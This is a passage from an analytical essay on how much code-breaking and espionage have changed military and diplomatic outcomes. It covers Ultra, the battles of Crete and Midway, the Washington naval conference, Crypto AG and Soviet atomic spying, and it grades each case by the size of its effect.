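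The decrypts could still have been useful. A pack that eventually found one convoy might first have spent days searching empty sea while other convoys got past, and the count would not show this. The analysts also tried to work out which convoys had escaped because of a decrypt. Between December 1942 and May 1943, every convoy but one between Britain and North America changed its route at least once, sometimes because of ice or to confuse the Germans. When the reason was a warning about U-boats, the records never showed whether it had come from a decrypt, an aircraft or direction finding, which locates a transmitter by taking bearings on its signal.

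Oehlen had much more detailed data, 43,272 scanned decrypts from December 1942 to the end of the war. Oehlen used software to read them and identify the days on which the Allies learned a particular U-boat's position, then compared that boat with others on patrol that had not recently revealed their positions. A U-boat normally sank about 0.9 merchant ships per hundred days on patrol. For at least five days after the Allies decrypted its position, the rate was about 0.7 lower, a fall of roughly 80%. The boats' sinking rates had not clearly differed in the days before.

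Decrypts put the U-boats in little more danger. A boat was only 1.1 percentage points less likely to survive the five days after a decrypt. Oehlen argues that this was partly because the Allies held back to protect their secret. A simulation based on these estimates suggests that decrypts saved 421 merchant ships between December 1942 and May 1945, 40% of those that would otherwise have been lost, along with about 6,700 seamen. The ships alone would have cost nearly 15 times as much as the code-breaking.

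The 80% may overstate what reading the messages achieved. A U-boat that radioed its position also exposed itself to direction finding, which could usually place it within an area of about 10,000 square miles. A captain may also have reported because he was about to do something other than attack, such as refuel. A better comparison would be with U-boats that sent their positions in messages the Allies failed to read.

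Oehlen's other test avoids this problem by using a quirk of German procedure. The Germans changed all the naval Enigma settings on odd days of the month but only some of them on even days, so the Allies solved the even days' keys about eight hours faster. U-boats hit 23% fewer ships on even days. It is hard to think of anything else in the war that would differ between odd and even days. But the gap in the number of ships hit was about as large in periods when the Allies could not read the cipher. Oehlen replies that losses were so much higher in those periods that the gap came to only 6% and could easily be chance. That reply is reasonable, but the test is still weaker than it first looks.

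Decrypts also helped the Allies hunt U-boats. The Operations Evaluation Group studied an area of the mid-Atlantic in the summer of 1943, where American carrier groups were attacking U-boats that had gathered to refuel. If a decrypt had revealed a U-boat's position within the previous five days, the boat had a 3.7% chance of being attacked on a given day, compared with 2.1% for other boats. The 3.7% figure is based on only nine attacks, though, and recent decrypts had revealed the positions of only five of the fifteen U-boats sunk.

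The Germans were also reading Allied messages about convoys. Between July 1942 and May 1943 they had useful decrypts on roughly half of the North Atlantic convoys, and the same study estimates that the Allies lost about 100 ships because of German code-breaking. Until the Allies changed their convoy code in June 1943, Ultra was partly making up for the insecurity of that code.

### North Africa

In the desert war, Ultra helped the British most by showing them where enemy supply ships would be. Erwin Rommel's German and Italian army received its fuel and ammunition from across the Mediterranean. In the autumn of 1941 the share of supply ships that the British sank rose from 20% to 50%, mostly because they were reading the Italian shipping cipher. The sinkings stopped Rommel from advancing, and with the help of decrypted army messages the British pushed him back across eastern Libya by the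 end of the year.

Germany responded by sending aircraft to neutralise Malta, the British base in the middle of the supply route. Bletchley could still read the shipping cipher, but the British could no longer do much with what they learned. They also lost the ability to read the German army key in December, and from January to June 1942 the Germans read the cipher of the American military attaché in Cairo. Rommel attacked in January and again a few months later at Gazala, in Libya, where he won a resounding victory. The British had known for a month that the second attack was coming, but not what form it would take.

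In June the intelligence advantage returned to the British. Bletchley began reading the main army keys with a delay of about a day, and Hinsley judged that by mid-July British commanders were getting more timely intelligence about more of the enemy's activities than any force in any other land campaign of the war. They needed time to learn to use it, and meanwhile lost Tobruk and retreated to El Alamein, in Egypt, where they stopped Rommel in July. Their commander, General Claude Auchinleck, thought Rommel would certainly have reached Cairo if the British had not had Ultra. The loss of the attaché's messages may also have helped, because it left Rommel less well informed just as British intelligence was improving.

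Rommel tried again at the end of August. The British had known his exact plan for two weeks but still did not beat him in the field. He gave up because he was short of supplies, as British forces had destroyed a third of the cargo and 41% of the fuel sent to him in the second half of August. By the time the British attacked from El Alamein in October, they had an advantage of about 5 to 1 in tanks and in the air, which Hinsley considers more important to the result than Ultra. The British failed to cut off Rommel's retreat even with a steady supply of decrypts.

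### Normandy

For the invasion of France in June 1944, the Allies needed to know how many German divisions, especially armoured ones, could reach the beaches in the first days. They could not learn this from Ultra until the end of 1943, because German forces in the west used telephone and telegraph lines instead of radio. In January 1944, aerial photographs, captured documents, and reports from agents and the French resistance led the Allies to double the length of the front they planned to attack.

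Early in 1944 the Germans sent more messages by radio, and in March Bletchley broke the Fish link between Berlin and Gerd von Rundstedt, the commander in the west. When the troops sailed, the Allied estimate of the 58 German divisions in the west contained only two errors that mattered. The Allies did not know exactly where the 21st Panzer Division was around Caen, and Hinsley blames this for their failure to take the city in the first two days. They also did not expect to find the 352nd Infantry Division on the coast, where it delayed the advance from two of the beaches. Hinsley argues that these setbacks give some idea of what would have happened if the Allies had known as little about the other divisions.

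Ultra provided nothing about the German army for the first 48 hours of the landings. On 10 June, decrypts revealed the location of the headquarters of the German armoured striking force, and Allied aircraft destroyed it the same day. Two days later, American troops learned from a decrypt of a counter-attack near Carentan in time to repel it.

Deutsch puts even more weight on deception. The Germans kept an army near Calais because they expected a second invasion there by an American army group that did not exist, and the Allies could check in the decrypts that the Germans still believed in it. The Allies had more decrypts than ever in the last nine months of the war, but Hinsley thinks they used them less well, notably before Arnhem and the German offensive in the Ardennes.

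### How long the war would have lasted without Ultra

Putting together the 1992 lecture and the 1993 talk, Hinsley's counterfactual goes like this:

1. Without Ultra, Rommel takes Egypt in the summer of 1942, and Britain loses Malta as well.
2. If the Allies carry on in the Mediterranean, they need until at least the summer of 1944 to clear North Africa, instead of May 1943. That is too late to invade France in 1944.
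3. If they abandon the Mediterranean and prepare to invade France directly, the U-boats hold them up. The Allies beat the U-boats in the end by building more ships and sinking more submarines, but again not in time for 1944.
4. An invasion in 1945 would face finished coastal defences, jet aircraft and a new generation of U-boats, while V-weapons bombarded Britain. The Allies therefore wait until 1946.
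5. The campaign from the beaches to Germany's surrender takes at least as long as the eleven months it really took. The war in Europe ends in 1947 at the earliest, two years late.

Hinsley concluded in 1993 that Ultra had shortened the war by at least two years and probably by four. Langhorne (2017), in *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998*, reports that at another time he gave a more cautious estimate of certainly one year and perhaps two. Hinsley did not claim that Ultra won the war. Britain and the Soviet Union survived 1941 with little or no help from it, and he thought Germany was bound to lose once the United States had joined them.

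It is doubtful that Egypt would have fallen without Ultra. Auchinleck thought it would have, and by July 1942 Rommel's army had requested maps of the main Egyptian cities. But Deutsch thinks Rommel's resources were so overstretched that he would hardly have reached the Nile delta or Suez, with or without Ultra. This objection is not quite fair, because the sinkings that Ultra made possible were one cause of the shortages, though they mattered less that spring, when Malta was out of action. Even if Egypt had held, the U-boats alone could have delayed the invasion.

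It is harder to say how long the U-boats could have delayed the invasion. Losing another 421 ships would have been very serious, but American yards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, the standard wartime cargo vessel, so the Allies could have replaced the ships in time, though not the crews and cargoes. They would also have responded to heavier losses, for instance by moving more bombers to the Atlantic. Deutsch notes that in late 1942 General Eisenhower diverted aircraft from bombing Germany to attack U-boat bases. According to Langhorne, Hinsley often said that the U-boats "would not have done us in" but would have added a year to the war. A year's delay would have put the invasion in 1945.

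The step from 1945 to 1946 seems the weakest. It counts Germany's extra year of new weapons and fortifications but gives little weight to the Allies' extra year of American production. It also assumes that an invasion in 1945 would have needed Ultra's precise information on German divisions. The Allies had already carried out one large invasion without such information, in French North Africa in November 1942. They sent far more troops to Morocco than they needed and badly underestimated how many Germany would send to Tunisia, but the landings succeeded. The defenders there were much weaker than those in Normandy, though, so this is only modest evidence against that assumption.

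Even if the invasion had been put off until 1946, the war might have ended first. The Soviet army might have defeated Germany alone, though Hinsley raises this possibility without settling it. The atomic bomb is a bigger problem for his estimate, because the United States had its first bombs ready by August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered. If Germany had still been fighting and the bombs had made it give up, Ultra would have shortened the war by months rather than years.

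When somebody in the audience raised the atomic bomb in 1993, Hinsley replied that proper counterfactual history can't really take it into account, though he admitted that the chances of its being used on Germany were quite high. His reply isn't convincing, because his scenario relies on German weapons due in 1945 and so should also include the American one that arrived that year. But the bomb doesn't set a firm limit on how much longer the war could have lasted, since the United States could make only a few a month at first, and Germany had kept fighting while bombers destroyed many of its cities.

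Ferris also thinks the usual figures are too high. He told the BBC that Bletchley hastened victory, but not necessarily by as much as earlier estimates claimed. He told CNN, in an interview carried by MyJoyOnline, that intelligence cannot win a war alone because "you have to have force". But in the BBC interview he also doubted that Britain could have won the Falklands War of 1982 without GCHQ, which gave commanders the Argentines' orders within hours.

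Deutsch, by contrast, considers victory in the spring of 1945 unthinkable without Ultra. He also quotes Rohwer, who asked why the war had lasted so long if the Allies knew everything in advance. Deutsch answers that Ultra could only wear the enemy down gradually, and that for long periods the Allies could read only some of the messages.

### Ultra on the scale of effect

Ultra decided some engagements, which is grade 1. The British fleet would not have caught the Italians off Cape Matapan in March 1941 without a few decrypts, and in February 1944 advance warning of a German counter-attack saved the Allied beachhead at Anzio, in Italy. Across the whole war Ultra belongs in grade 2, because it changed the war's length and its toll in ships and lives. There is good evidence that it saved ships and lives, though not for the exact numbers. It plausibly shortened the war by several months to a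 year or so. It could have shortened it by four years only if, without Ultra, nearly everything had gone Germany's way and there had been no atomic bomb.

Grade 3 would mean the Allies would have lost without Ultra. Deutsch comes nearest to suggesting this when he asks whether Stalin might have made a separate peace if the Germans had still held France. Nobody can rule that out, but there is little evidence for it, and even Hinsley, who credited Ultra with shortening the war by as much as four years, expected the Allies to win without it. There is no case for grade 4. Britain had read Enigma since 1940, yet it came out of the war deep in debt and lost most of its empire over the next twenty years.

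## Comparisons of battles: when foreknowledge decided the outcome

Ultra's effect is hard to separate from everything else the Allies did, because it influenced so many operations over so many years. Single battles are easier to judge, because they are short and historians often know what each commander had learned beforehand. Historians who compare battles still disagree about how much foreknowledge matters.

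The best-known sceptic is the British military historian John Keegan, whose book *Intelligence in War* (2003) covers cases from Nelson's pursuit of the French fleet to al-Qaeda. Keegan accepts that a better-informed commander fights on better terms, but his message, as quoted in Carr's review of the book, is that victory is "bought with blood rather than brains". He argues that enemies who want a battle will find each other anyway, and that force and willpower then usually settle it.

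David Kahn, a historian of code-breaking, called intelligence "a secondary factor in war" in 1991. In Kahn's view, it multiplies and guides force but cannot replace it, and the Allies would have won the Second World War even if the Axis had had better intelligence. For most of history it mattered even less. The Victorian historian Edward Creasy chose fifteen decisive battles, and Kahn thinks intelligence drove the result of only one, Rome's victory over Carthage at the Metaurus in 207 BC. In the nineteenth century, railways and general staffs gave armies detailed plans worth discovering and officers whose job was to study the enemy's plans. Radio then let each side listen to the other's senior commanders, often in time to act.

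In *Intelligence in War: It Can Be Decisive*, an article in the CIA's journal, Elder (2006) answers Keegan with five battles: Bull Run, Tannenberg, Midway, Inchon and the Israeli air strike of 1967. Elder argues that the winners would probably have lost without accurate intelligence, but concedes that intelligence alone won none of these battles. Warner, in a review titled *Intelligence in War*, could think of no working historian of intelligence who would reject Keegan's main point. The two positions are compatible, because Keegan mainly denies that foreknowledge is enough to win, while Elder claims that some winners needed it.

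### Crete, May 1941

After driving the British out of Greece in April 1941, Germany prepared to take Crete from the air, though nobody had ever captured an island that way. Bletchley Park was reading the German air force's messages. On 6 May it sent Crete the German plan: paratroops would seize the airfields at Maleme, Retimo and Heraklion, aircraft would bring in more troops, and ships would follow with supplies. On 19 May it warned that the attack would come the next day. Perlberg (1992), in *Intelligence Lessons Learned from the Battle for Crete May 1941*, considers this as close to perfect intelligence as anyone will get.

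*The Battle of Crete 1941*, a sceptical essay about the decrypts, puts the Allied force under the New Zealand general Bernard Freyberg at about 42,000 men and the German force sent against it at 22,000. The attackers knew very little about the defences, and many parachuted straight onto Allied positions. They suffered more than 1,800 casualties on the first day and had not secured an airfield by evening.

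That night Lieutenant Colonel Andrew withdrew the defenders from the hill overlooking Maleme airfield, because he had lost contact with at least two of his four companies and the reinforcements he expected had not come. German paratroops climbed the empty hill in the dark. The next day about 40 transport aircraft landed at Maleme with some 650 mountain troops, and more kept coming. Richter (2013), in *Operation Mercury, the Invasion of Crete*, thinks a single heavy machine gun on the hill could have seriously disrupted or prevented the landings. A counter-attack on 22 May failed, and on 27 May the British decided to evacuate.

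Freyberg had kept much of his force watching the beaches because he expected a major landing from the sea. He had some reason to expect one. A summary of the German plan sent to him on 13 May, which mixed decrypted orders with guesswork by British intelligence officers, predicted that 10,000 Germans would come by sea. But his own headquarters had stated in a paper on 12 May that the whole German plan depended on the airfields and that any sea landings would be secondary. Only about two battalions set out by sea, mostly in small boats, and the Royal Navy stopped them.

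He also had little freedom to use the decrypts. General Wavell, his superior in Cairo, had told him not to act on Ultra unless another source confirmed it, and he could not discuss it with his staff. He could not ask Bletchley questions either, such as how many paratroops the Germans had left. Perlberg thinks that if Freyberg had known how few there were, he might have seen how much the Germans needed an airfield. Once the fighting began, the decrypts arrived too late or covered the wrong things, and on the first night he had none showing how badly the Germans had suffered. An Australian unit on the island was picking up German reports from around Maleme, many in plain language, but Freyberg's intelligence staff lacked the training to use them properly.

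Bennett, who drafted some of the signals to Freyberg, says in *Ultra and Crete* that the course of the battle is plain enough, and that the dispute is about the intelligence and what people did with it. Richter blames the defeat mainly on German control of the air and on a British system of command in which officers waited for orders, while German junior officers acted on their own. Milan, in *Enigma decrypts and the Battle of Crete*, similarly quotes the historian Max Hastings as saying that decrypts could change outcomes only when the troops were strong and competent enough to use them.

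*The Battle of Crete 1941* goes further and argues that the battle would have gone the same way without Ultra. A British brigadier had predicted in November 1940 that airborne troops would probably land at the three airfields, and most of the garrison's positions followed from plans made before the important decrypts arrived. The historian Antony Beevor also says, in an interview with Rees, that a brigadier had identified every drop zone months earlier. Ultra added the date, but Freyberg did not pass it on to his troops. Crete is therefore a weaker test of foreknowledge than it first appears, because an answer that confirms what a commander already intends to do tells him little.

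### Midway, June 1942

A year later Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto sent most of the Japanese navy to capture Midway, a small American atoll in the Pacific, and to destroy the American aircraft carriers when they came to defend it. Code-breakers at Pearl Harbor under Joseph Rochefort, working with colleagues in Melbourne and Washington, learned that a carrier force was preparing to attack a place the Japanese called AF. The Americans are said to have checked that AF was Midway by having the island send an uncoded radio message that it was short of water. The U.S. Department of Defense's *A Priceless Advantage* finds no direct evidence that this ruse took place, but on 22 May Melbourne translated a Japanese message about a water shortage at AF.

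According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Battle of Midway*, Rochefort's team then solved the cipher that hid the dates and predicted an attack on 4 June. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, also pressed his intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, to say where the Japanese carriers would be when the Americans first saw them. Layton answered 175 nautical miles from Midway, on a bearing of 325 degrees, at six in the morning, and he was very nearly right.

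Many officers doubted the forecast. Planners in Washington expected an offensive towards Australia and Fiji, and the army commander in Hawaii wanted to protect Oahu instead. Station HYPO's *How Codebreakers Helped Secure U.S. Victory in the Battle of Midway* (2025) recounts that Rochefort was supposed to send his findings to Washington for analysis but passed them straight to Layton. Nimitz told a captain on his staff to argue against the forecast at every opportunity, but the arguments did not change his mind. He committed three carriers even though intercepted radio was, in his words, the "sole source of information".

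The forces that could affect the result at Midway were roughly balanced, despite the battle's reputation as a victory against the odds. *Battle of Midway* (Cox, 2017) counts four Japanese carriers with 248 aircraft against three American carriers with 233 aircraft and another 127 on the island. Yamamoto's battleships were hundreds of miles behind, too far away to matter. Foreknowledge helped to produce this balance. War on the Rocks' *The Battle of Midway* explains that it justified sending the carrier *Yorktown*, damaged the month before, back into action after a few days of frantic repairs. Foreknowledge also let the American carriers wait in ambush north-east of Midway, and let the island's aircraft take off before the Japanese could catch them on the ground.

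The ambush still nearly failed. The *Hornet*'s dive-bombers flew the wrong way and never found the enemy. The carriers' 41 torpedo planes scored no hits and only six returned, but their attacks helped keep the Japanese from launching a strike of their own. Then three squadrons of dive-bombers from the other two carriers happened to arrive at the same moment. Two of them had followed a Japanese destroyer that was hurrying back to its fleet. The three squadrons crippled three Japanese carriers, and American aircraft crippled the fourth that afternoon. The Americans lost the *Yorktown*.

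Keegan uses these accidents to argue that good intelligence does not guarantee victory. Elder replies that chance affects every battle, and that the Americans could not have set the ambush without the decrypts. To test how much luck mattered, *Revisiting the Battle of Midway* (Bongers and Torres, 2017) simulates the battle 100,000 times per scenario, using equations related to Lanchester's but designed for fleets that attack in waves. If the *Hornet*'s dive-bombers had found their target, Japan would almost always have lost all four carriers, with little or no loss to the Americans. With a fifth Japanese carrier present, Japan would have lost about 2.7 carriers on average and the United States 1.5. Bongers and Torres conclude that Japan had almost no chance of winning.

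That seems too strong. They took the hit rates from the real battle, so the model treats the lucky arrival of the dive-bombers as typical. When they divide the five-carrier battle into phases and allow a second Japanese counter-attack, which they consider very unlikely, their averages add up to about 2.5 American carriers lost and 2.0 Japanese. More importantly, the American carriers are already near Midway in every scenario, so the model doesn't cover what would have happened without the code-breakers.

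The Americans probably could not have won at Midway without foreknowledge, so the battle is a solid case of grade 1. It probably also reaches grade 2. Although American shipyards were building thirteen more carriers and even Yamamoto expected the United States to win a long war, Cox thinks a defeat would have made it very difficult for President Roosevelt to keep giving priority to the war against Germany.

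### What differed between the two battles

Crete and Midway are an imperfect comparison, since one was a twelve-day fight for an island and the other a naval battle decided mostly in a day. The commanders differed most clearly in what they could do with their warning. Nimitz could move carriers where the enemy did not expect them. Freyberg's men had left most of their transport and heavy weapons in Greece, German aircraft made it dangerous to move by day, and he had so few radios that he could hardly control a battle once it began.

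Nimitz was also free to risk his fleet on a single unconfirmed source, and he could judge that source by its record, because the same code-breakers had guided him before the Battle of the Coral Sea in May. He could question Layton until he got an answer precise enough to use, whereas Freyberg received only what Bletchley chose to send. A question-answering AI would be more like Layton in this respect, but it could not have known how many paratroops Germany had left without some evidence of the number.

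Luck may have mattered as much as any of this. Beevor, in *Crete*, thinks the German commander would have had to admit defeat if just one platoon had still been beside Maleme airfield the next morning. In that case Crete, which Keegan uses to show that good intelligence isn't enough to win, would probably now be a standard example of a battle won by intelligence.

### The other battles

At Tannenberg, in August 1914, a German army in East Prussia faced two Russian armies, each about its own size, and could not fight both at once. The Russians often sent their radio messages uncoded, and on 27 August the Germans intercepted two important ones. One showed that the northern army was at least three days away from helping the southern one. The other gave the southern army's positions and planned route. The German commanders had already considered turning south, which would leave the north almost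 undefended, and the messages convinced them they could risk it. They surrounded the southern army and took about 95,000 prisoners. The battle is a real case of MacKay's example, in which a smaller force wins by fighting the parts of a larger one separately.

Israel spent years preparing its air strike of June 1967. Its agents, some working as cooks on Egyptian bases, reported where each aircraft stood, when the radar controllers changed shifts and when senior officers would be away. The Israelis attacked while Egypt's air force commander was out of contact with his forces. Only eight Egyptian fighters took off to defend their airfields, and Israel shot down all of them. Elder points out that Egypt's intelligence was dreadful, so the result also reflects how little Egypt knew.

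| Battle | What the winner knew | Forces | Result | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bull Run, 1861 | The date and route of the Union advance, from a spy ring in Washington | 36,000 Union troops; 33,800 Confederates in two separate armies | The Confederates joined forces and won | 1, perhaps 2 |
| Tannenberg, 1914 | Russian positions, plans and delays | One German army; two Russian armies of similar size | Germany destroyed one Russian army | 1, perhaps 2 |
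| Inchon, 1950 | Tides, mudflats and weak local defences | Few defenders nearby; 98,000 North Koreans committed around Pusan | UN forces landed and took Seoul within two weeks | 1 |
| Air strike on Egypt, 1967 | The location and daily routine of every squadron | About 200 Israeli aircraft; 430 Egyptian | Israel destroyed three-quarters of Egypt's air force in hours | 1, probably 2 |

The grades rely on Elder's accounts and are generous. Inchon is the least convincing case, since the UN forces also controlled the sea. Their scouts found that the mudflats chosen for the landing would not support armed marines. That discovery may have averted a disaster, but a side that strong might have recovered from one.

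### Problems with choosing cases

Elder chose five victories by the better-informed side and left out defeats such as Crete, so his list cannot show how often foreknowledge succeeds. Keegan's cases are more varied, but a review from the Hoover Institution argues that they don't support his conclusion. In the Shenandoah Valley in 1862, for example, the Confederate general Stonewall Jackson evaded much stronger Union forces for as long as he knew the ground better than they did, and lost once that advantage had gone. Keegan treats the campaign as proof that intelligence cannot overcome superior force, but the reviewer argues that Jackson did overcome it while his intelligence was better.

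According to the same review, Keegan's method makes his conclusion almost a tautology. If a historian breaks a battle down into dozens of causes, none is likely to stand out as the most important. Elder's method has the opposite weakness, because it can make any necessary cause look decisive. Nimitz would have lost at Midway without the code-breakers, but he would also have lost without fuel, which nobody credits with the victory. A fairer test is whether a commander with the ordinary amount of information would have lost. Midway easily passes this test, but Inchon may not.

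Creasy chose his battles for their importance, so his list is less biased for this purpose, but it ends with Waterloo in 1815, long before radio. Intelligence may matter more in recent wars. The Hoover reviewer notes that one tank's chance of destroying another with a single shot rose from at most 20% to about 90% in fifty years, so an army that finds a target is now much more likely to destroy it. This applies only to armies that have modern weapons.

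### When foreknowledge has decided battles

With so few cases, any pattern is tentative. In the clearest cases, the informed side was weaker overall but roughly equal where the fighting took place. Foreknowledge helped a small force avoid an open battle with a much larger one rather than win it. In 1967 the Arab forces together outnumbered Israel three to one in aircraft and seven to one in artillery, but Israel destroyed most of Egypt's aircraft before they could take off. Elder also mentions Singapore in 1942, where 35,000 Japanese defeated about 146,000 British troops, but attributes this to British misjudgement of Japan rather than to any special Japanese foreknowledge. On Crete, the winning side was both outnumbered and badly informed.

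The information also has to change what the commander does, and arrive early enough. Before Bull Run, the Confederate president ignored a first warning and moved his second army only after another warning came on 16 July. The reinforcements that turned the battle reached the area the night before it began, so a warning that came a day or two later might have been useless.

Foreknowledge of a plan also helps only if the enemy sticks to it. The Japanese changed their codes a week before Midway but went ahead with the operation. In their war games, the officer playing the Americans had set much the same ambush as Nimitz later did, and the umpires ruled it impossible.

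Foreknowledge has mattered most where the first strike could decide the battle. Carriers and parked aircraft can lose their fighting power in minutes, so an advantage lasting one morning may be enough. On Crete, by contrast, the defenders did well on the first day, which Ultra had warned them about, but lost the island over the next eleven days.

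## Decades of secret access: diplomacy, industrial espionage and markets

Advance knowledge of a battle is useful for a few days, but some governments have read their rivals' messages or stolen their technology for decades. If many small gains from better information add up to lasting power, these governments should have pulled steadily ahead.

### The Washington naval conference

In November 1921 the main naval powers met in Washington to stop an expensive race to build battleships. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan limit their fleets in the ratio 10:10:6, which roughly matched their existing strength. Japan wanted a ratio of 10:10:7.

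A small American code-breaking office under Herbert Yardley was reading the telegrams between Tokyo and its delegates. On 28 November Tokyo sent the delegates its fallback positions. They were to avoid a clash with the United States and try for 6.5 if they could not get 7. As a last resort, they could accept 6 in return for a freeze on fortifications in the Pacific. Hughes held out for 6, and Japan accepted it about two weeks later.

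Under the treaty, the United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, and Japan could have 315,000. At a ratio of 6.5 to 10, Japan would have had 341,250 tons, and at 7 to 10, 367,500. The treaty limited a single ship to 35,000 tons, so the decrypts can have gained the United States an advantage of at most one and a half battleships.

Japan might well have accepted 6 anyway. Its navy was taking about a third of the national budget, the United States could easily outbuild it, and the admiral who led the delegation thought Japan could not afford the race. The decrypts probably helped Hughes most by removing the fear that holding out would wreck the conference. Japan also got the freeze on fortifications it wanted, which left the American bases in Guam and the Philippines weaker when war came in 1941. The decrypts deserve grade 1 at most, because they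 helped settle one point in a negotiation. Japan changed its ciphers after Yardley described the affair in a 1931 memoir, and it left the treaty at the end of 1936.

Britain had even closer access to American diplomacy during the War of Independence but gained less from it (grade 0). Edward Bancroft, a British agent who worked for the American mission in Paris, reported on its talks with the French. Britain still could not stop France from signing an alliance with the Americans in 1778, and news from Paris reached British commanders across the Atlantic too late to be much use.

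### Crypto AG

The longest-running case on record is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought it in June 1970. The company supplied secure machines to friendly governments and weakened ones to the rest. The weakened machines' output looked random but repeated itself often enough for the National Security Agency (NSA), the American code-breaking service, to read it, at times in seconds instead of months. According to Crypto Museum, the CIA became the sole owner in June 1994. It sold the company's assets in 2018.

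The details come from internal CIA and BND histories that the Washington Post obtained, in an investigation reprinted in the Daily Herald as *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies and adversaries*. At times, including in the 1980s, roughly 40% of the foreign government messages the NSA decoded came from Crypto machines. American code-breakers could read 80 to 90% of Iran's traffic, and intercepted more than 19,000 Iranian messages during the Iran-Iraq War.

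| Event | What the machines gave away | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Camp David talks, 1978 | The Egyptian president's messages to Cairo | Egypt and Israel agreed on a framework for peace |
| Iran hostage crisis, 1979–81 | Iranian and Algerian messages about the negotiations | Iran held 52 Americans for 444 days |
| Falklands War, 1982 | Argentine messages, some of whose contents Washington passed to London | Britain retook the islands |
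| Berlin disco bombing, 1986 | Libyan messages about the attack | The bomb killed three people, and the United States bombed Libya ten days later |
| Hunt for Manuel Noriega, 1989 | Vatican messages showing where the Panamanian leader was hiding | Noriega surrendered to American troops, who had already invaded Panama |

The Iran hostage crisis is probably the closest precedent for a leader with a question-answering AI. President Carter regularly telephoned Bobby Ray Inman, the head of the NSA, to ask how the Iranian government was reacting to the latest American message, and Inman says the agency could answer about 85% of the time. But Iran kept the hostages until minutes after Carter left office. Carter could find out what the Iranians thought of each offer, but he had little to offer that they wanted and no safe way to use force. A rescue attempt in April 1980 failed in the desert. A cleverer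 adviser might have suggested a better offer, which Carter could not get from decrypted messages.

American intelligence had also failed to foresee the revolution that led to the crisis. Reading a government's cables is little help in predicting a revolution when the revolutionaries don't communicate by cable.

The CIA history maintains that the operation helped the United States to win the Cold War. This claim is hard to check because the two histories say little about how anyone used the intelligence, and their writers had reason to be proud of the operation. The Soviet Union and China distrusted Crypto AG and never bought its machines, so the operation gave the Americans only what third countries wrote about these main rivals. The Falklands War is the strongest candidate for a larger effect. Ferris doubts that Britain could have won it without signals intelligence, but the CIA history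 gives no details of what the Americans passed on. Crypto AG reached grade 1 in several crises and perhaps grade 2 in the Falklands.

West Germany shared the source for 23 years. Dobson (2020) argues in *Operation Rubicon* that this made it a dominant power in signals intelligence, globally as well as in Europe. That may be true of its ability to collect messages, but the access did not make it dominant in any other way. West Germany could not follow up a decrypted message with an air strike or an invasion, as the United States could.

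### What spies gave the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union is the hardest case for the view that superior information brings lasting power. Its agents worked inside the British foreign and intelligence services, the American government and the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Stalin knew about the bomb project well before Harry Truman, who received a full briefing only after becoming president in April 1945.

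In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists tested a close copy on 29 August 1949, about four years before the date the CIA had considered most likely. A committee of the US Congress estimated in 1951 that spying had saved them at least eighteen months, and the historian David Holloway put it at one or two years. Soviet physicists tested a better design of their own in September 1951, which suggests that two years is near the upper limit, although they had by then learned a good deal from building the copy. Spying could not have saved them much more, because the slowest part of the work was finding uranium and building the plants to turn it into plutonium.

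Getting the bomb a year or two earlier may still have mattered. Stalin approved North Korea's invasion of the South in early 1950, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test. Without espionage he probably would not have had a bomb by then, and might have been more cautious. But he also had other reasons to think the risk had fallen, such as the Communist victory in China and the withdrawal of American troops from Korea.

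The political spies are harder to assess. Stalin reportedly saw Western briefing papers before the Yalta conference in February 1945, where he got much of what he wanted in Eastern Europe, but his army already occupied most of the region. From the late 1960s to 1985, the American naval communications specialist John Walker sold the Soviets the settings for US Navy cipher machines. A KGB defector said this had let them read more than a million messages. In a war at sea, that might have helped the Soviets as much as Ultra helped the Allies, but nobody knows because there was no war.

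The Soviet Union broke up six years after Walker's arrest. Its spies had supplied Western secrets, but the reasons for the West's economic success were mostly not secret. An AI adviser could have done more than the spies by drawing up reforms for the Soviet economy. However, Soviet economists had already proposed some in the 1960s, and officials undid most of them. Soviet espionage did not change who won the Cold War. It belongs in grade 2, mainly because it helped the Soviet Union build an atomic bomb sooner.

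### Quiggin's case against espionage

The Australian economist John Quiggin argues in *Gentlemen don't read other gentlemen's mail, yet again* (John Q, 2023) that espionage has hardly ever mattered. The title comes from a remark by Henry Stimson, the secretary of state who closed Yardley's office in 1929. Quiggin's main argument is from game theory. If counterspies can plant enough false information, a spymaster has no reason to believe one report over another, so even the true ones are useless. In the example of the convoy and the two roads, the advice would be worth nothing if the enemy planted enough lies to make the adviser right only half the time.

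Quiggin allows two possible exceptions. An army at war sends too many messages to fake them all, and someone who steals the design of a secret weapon can build it and see whether it works. But Quiggin thinks the only real secret of the atomic bomb was that it could be made to work. He estimates that spies saved the Soviets about a year, and says China, France and Israel built their bombs without significant help from spies. This last point is weaker than it sounds, because China had Soviet technical help and Israel had French help.

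The best reply came from a commenter, Peter T, who pointed out that intelligence services mostly observe things that are hard to fake. A state preparing an invasion has to move units, bring them up to readiness and send them many orders. Diplomatic instructions are also hard to fake, since Tokyo could not have planted false ones in 1921 without misleading its own delegates. Another commenter noted that American agencies had correctly warned that Russia was likely to invade Ukraine in 2022, when many people scoffed. Quiggin answered with a report that senators were unhappy with the same agencies, which had badly misjudged how the war would go. Both are right, because the agencies could observe Russia's hidden preparations but had to forecast the course of the war.

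Quiggin's conclusion is therefore stronger than the argument for it. In 1980 the United States had plenty of true information about Iran and no reason to doubt it, but had no useful way to act on it.

Another defence of spying is that it makes everyone safer. The Independent reports that when the Americans complained in 1987 about Soviet bugs in their Moscow embassy, Mikhail Gorbachev replied that spying was a critical way to promote stability. Jack Matlock, a former US ambassador to Moscow, wrote that governments use spying to check whether others are keeping their agreements. But both sides share that benefit, so it gives neither power over the other.

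### East Germany's stolen technology

One commenter told Quiggin that industrial espionage, at least, can be very valuable. The evidence on this is unusually good because a database of what East German informants in the West sent home survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. It lists 189,725 items that the Stasi, the security ministry, received between 1970 and 1989, or about 26 a day.

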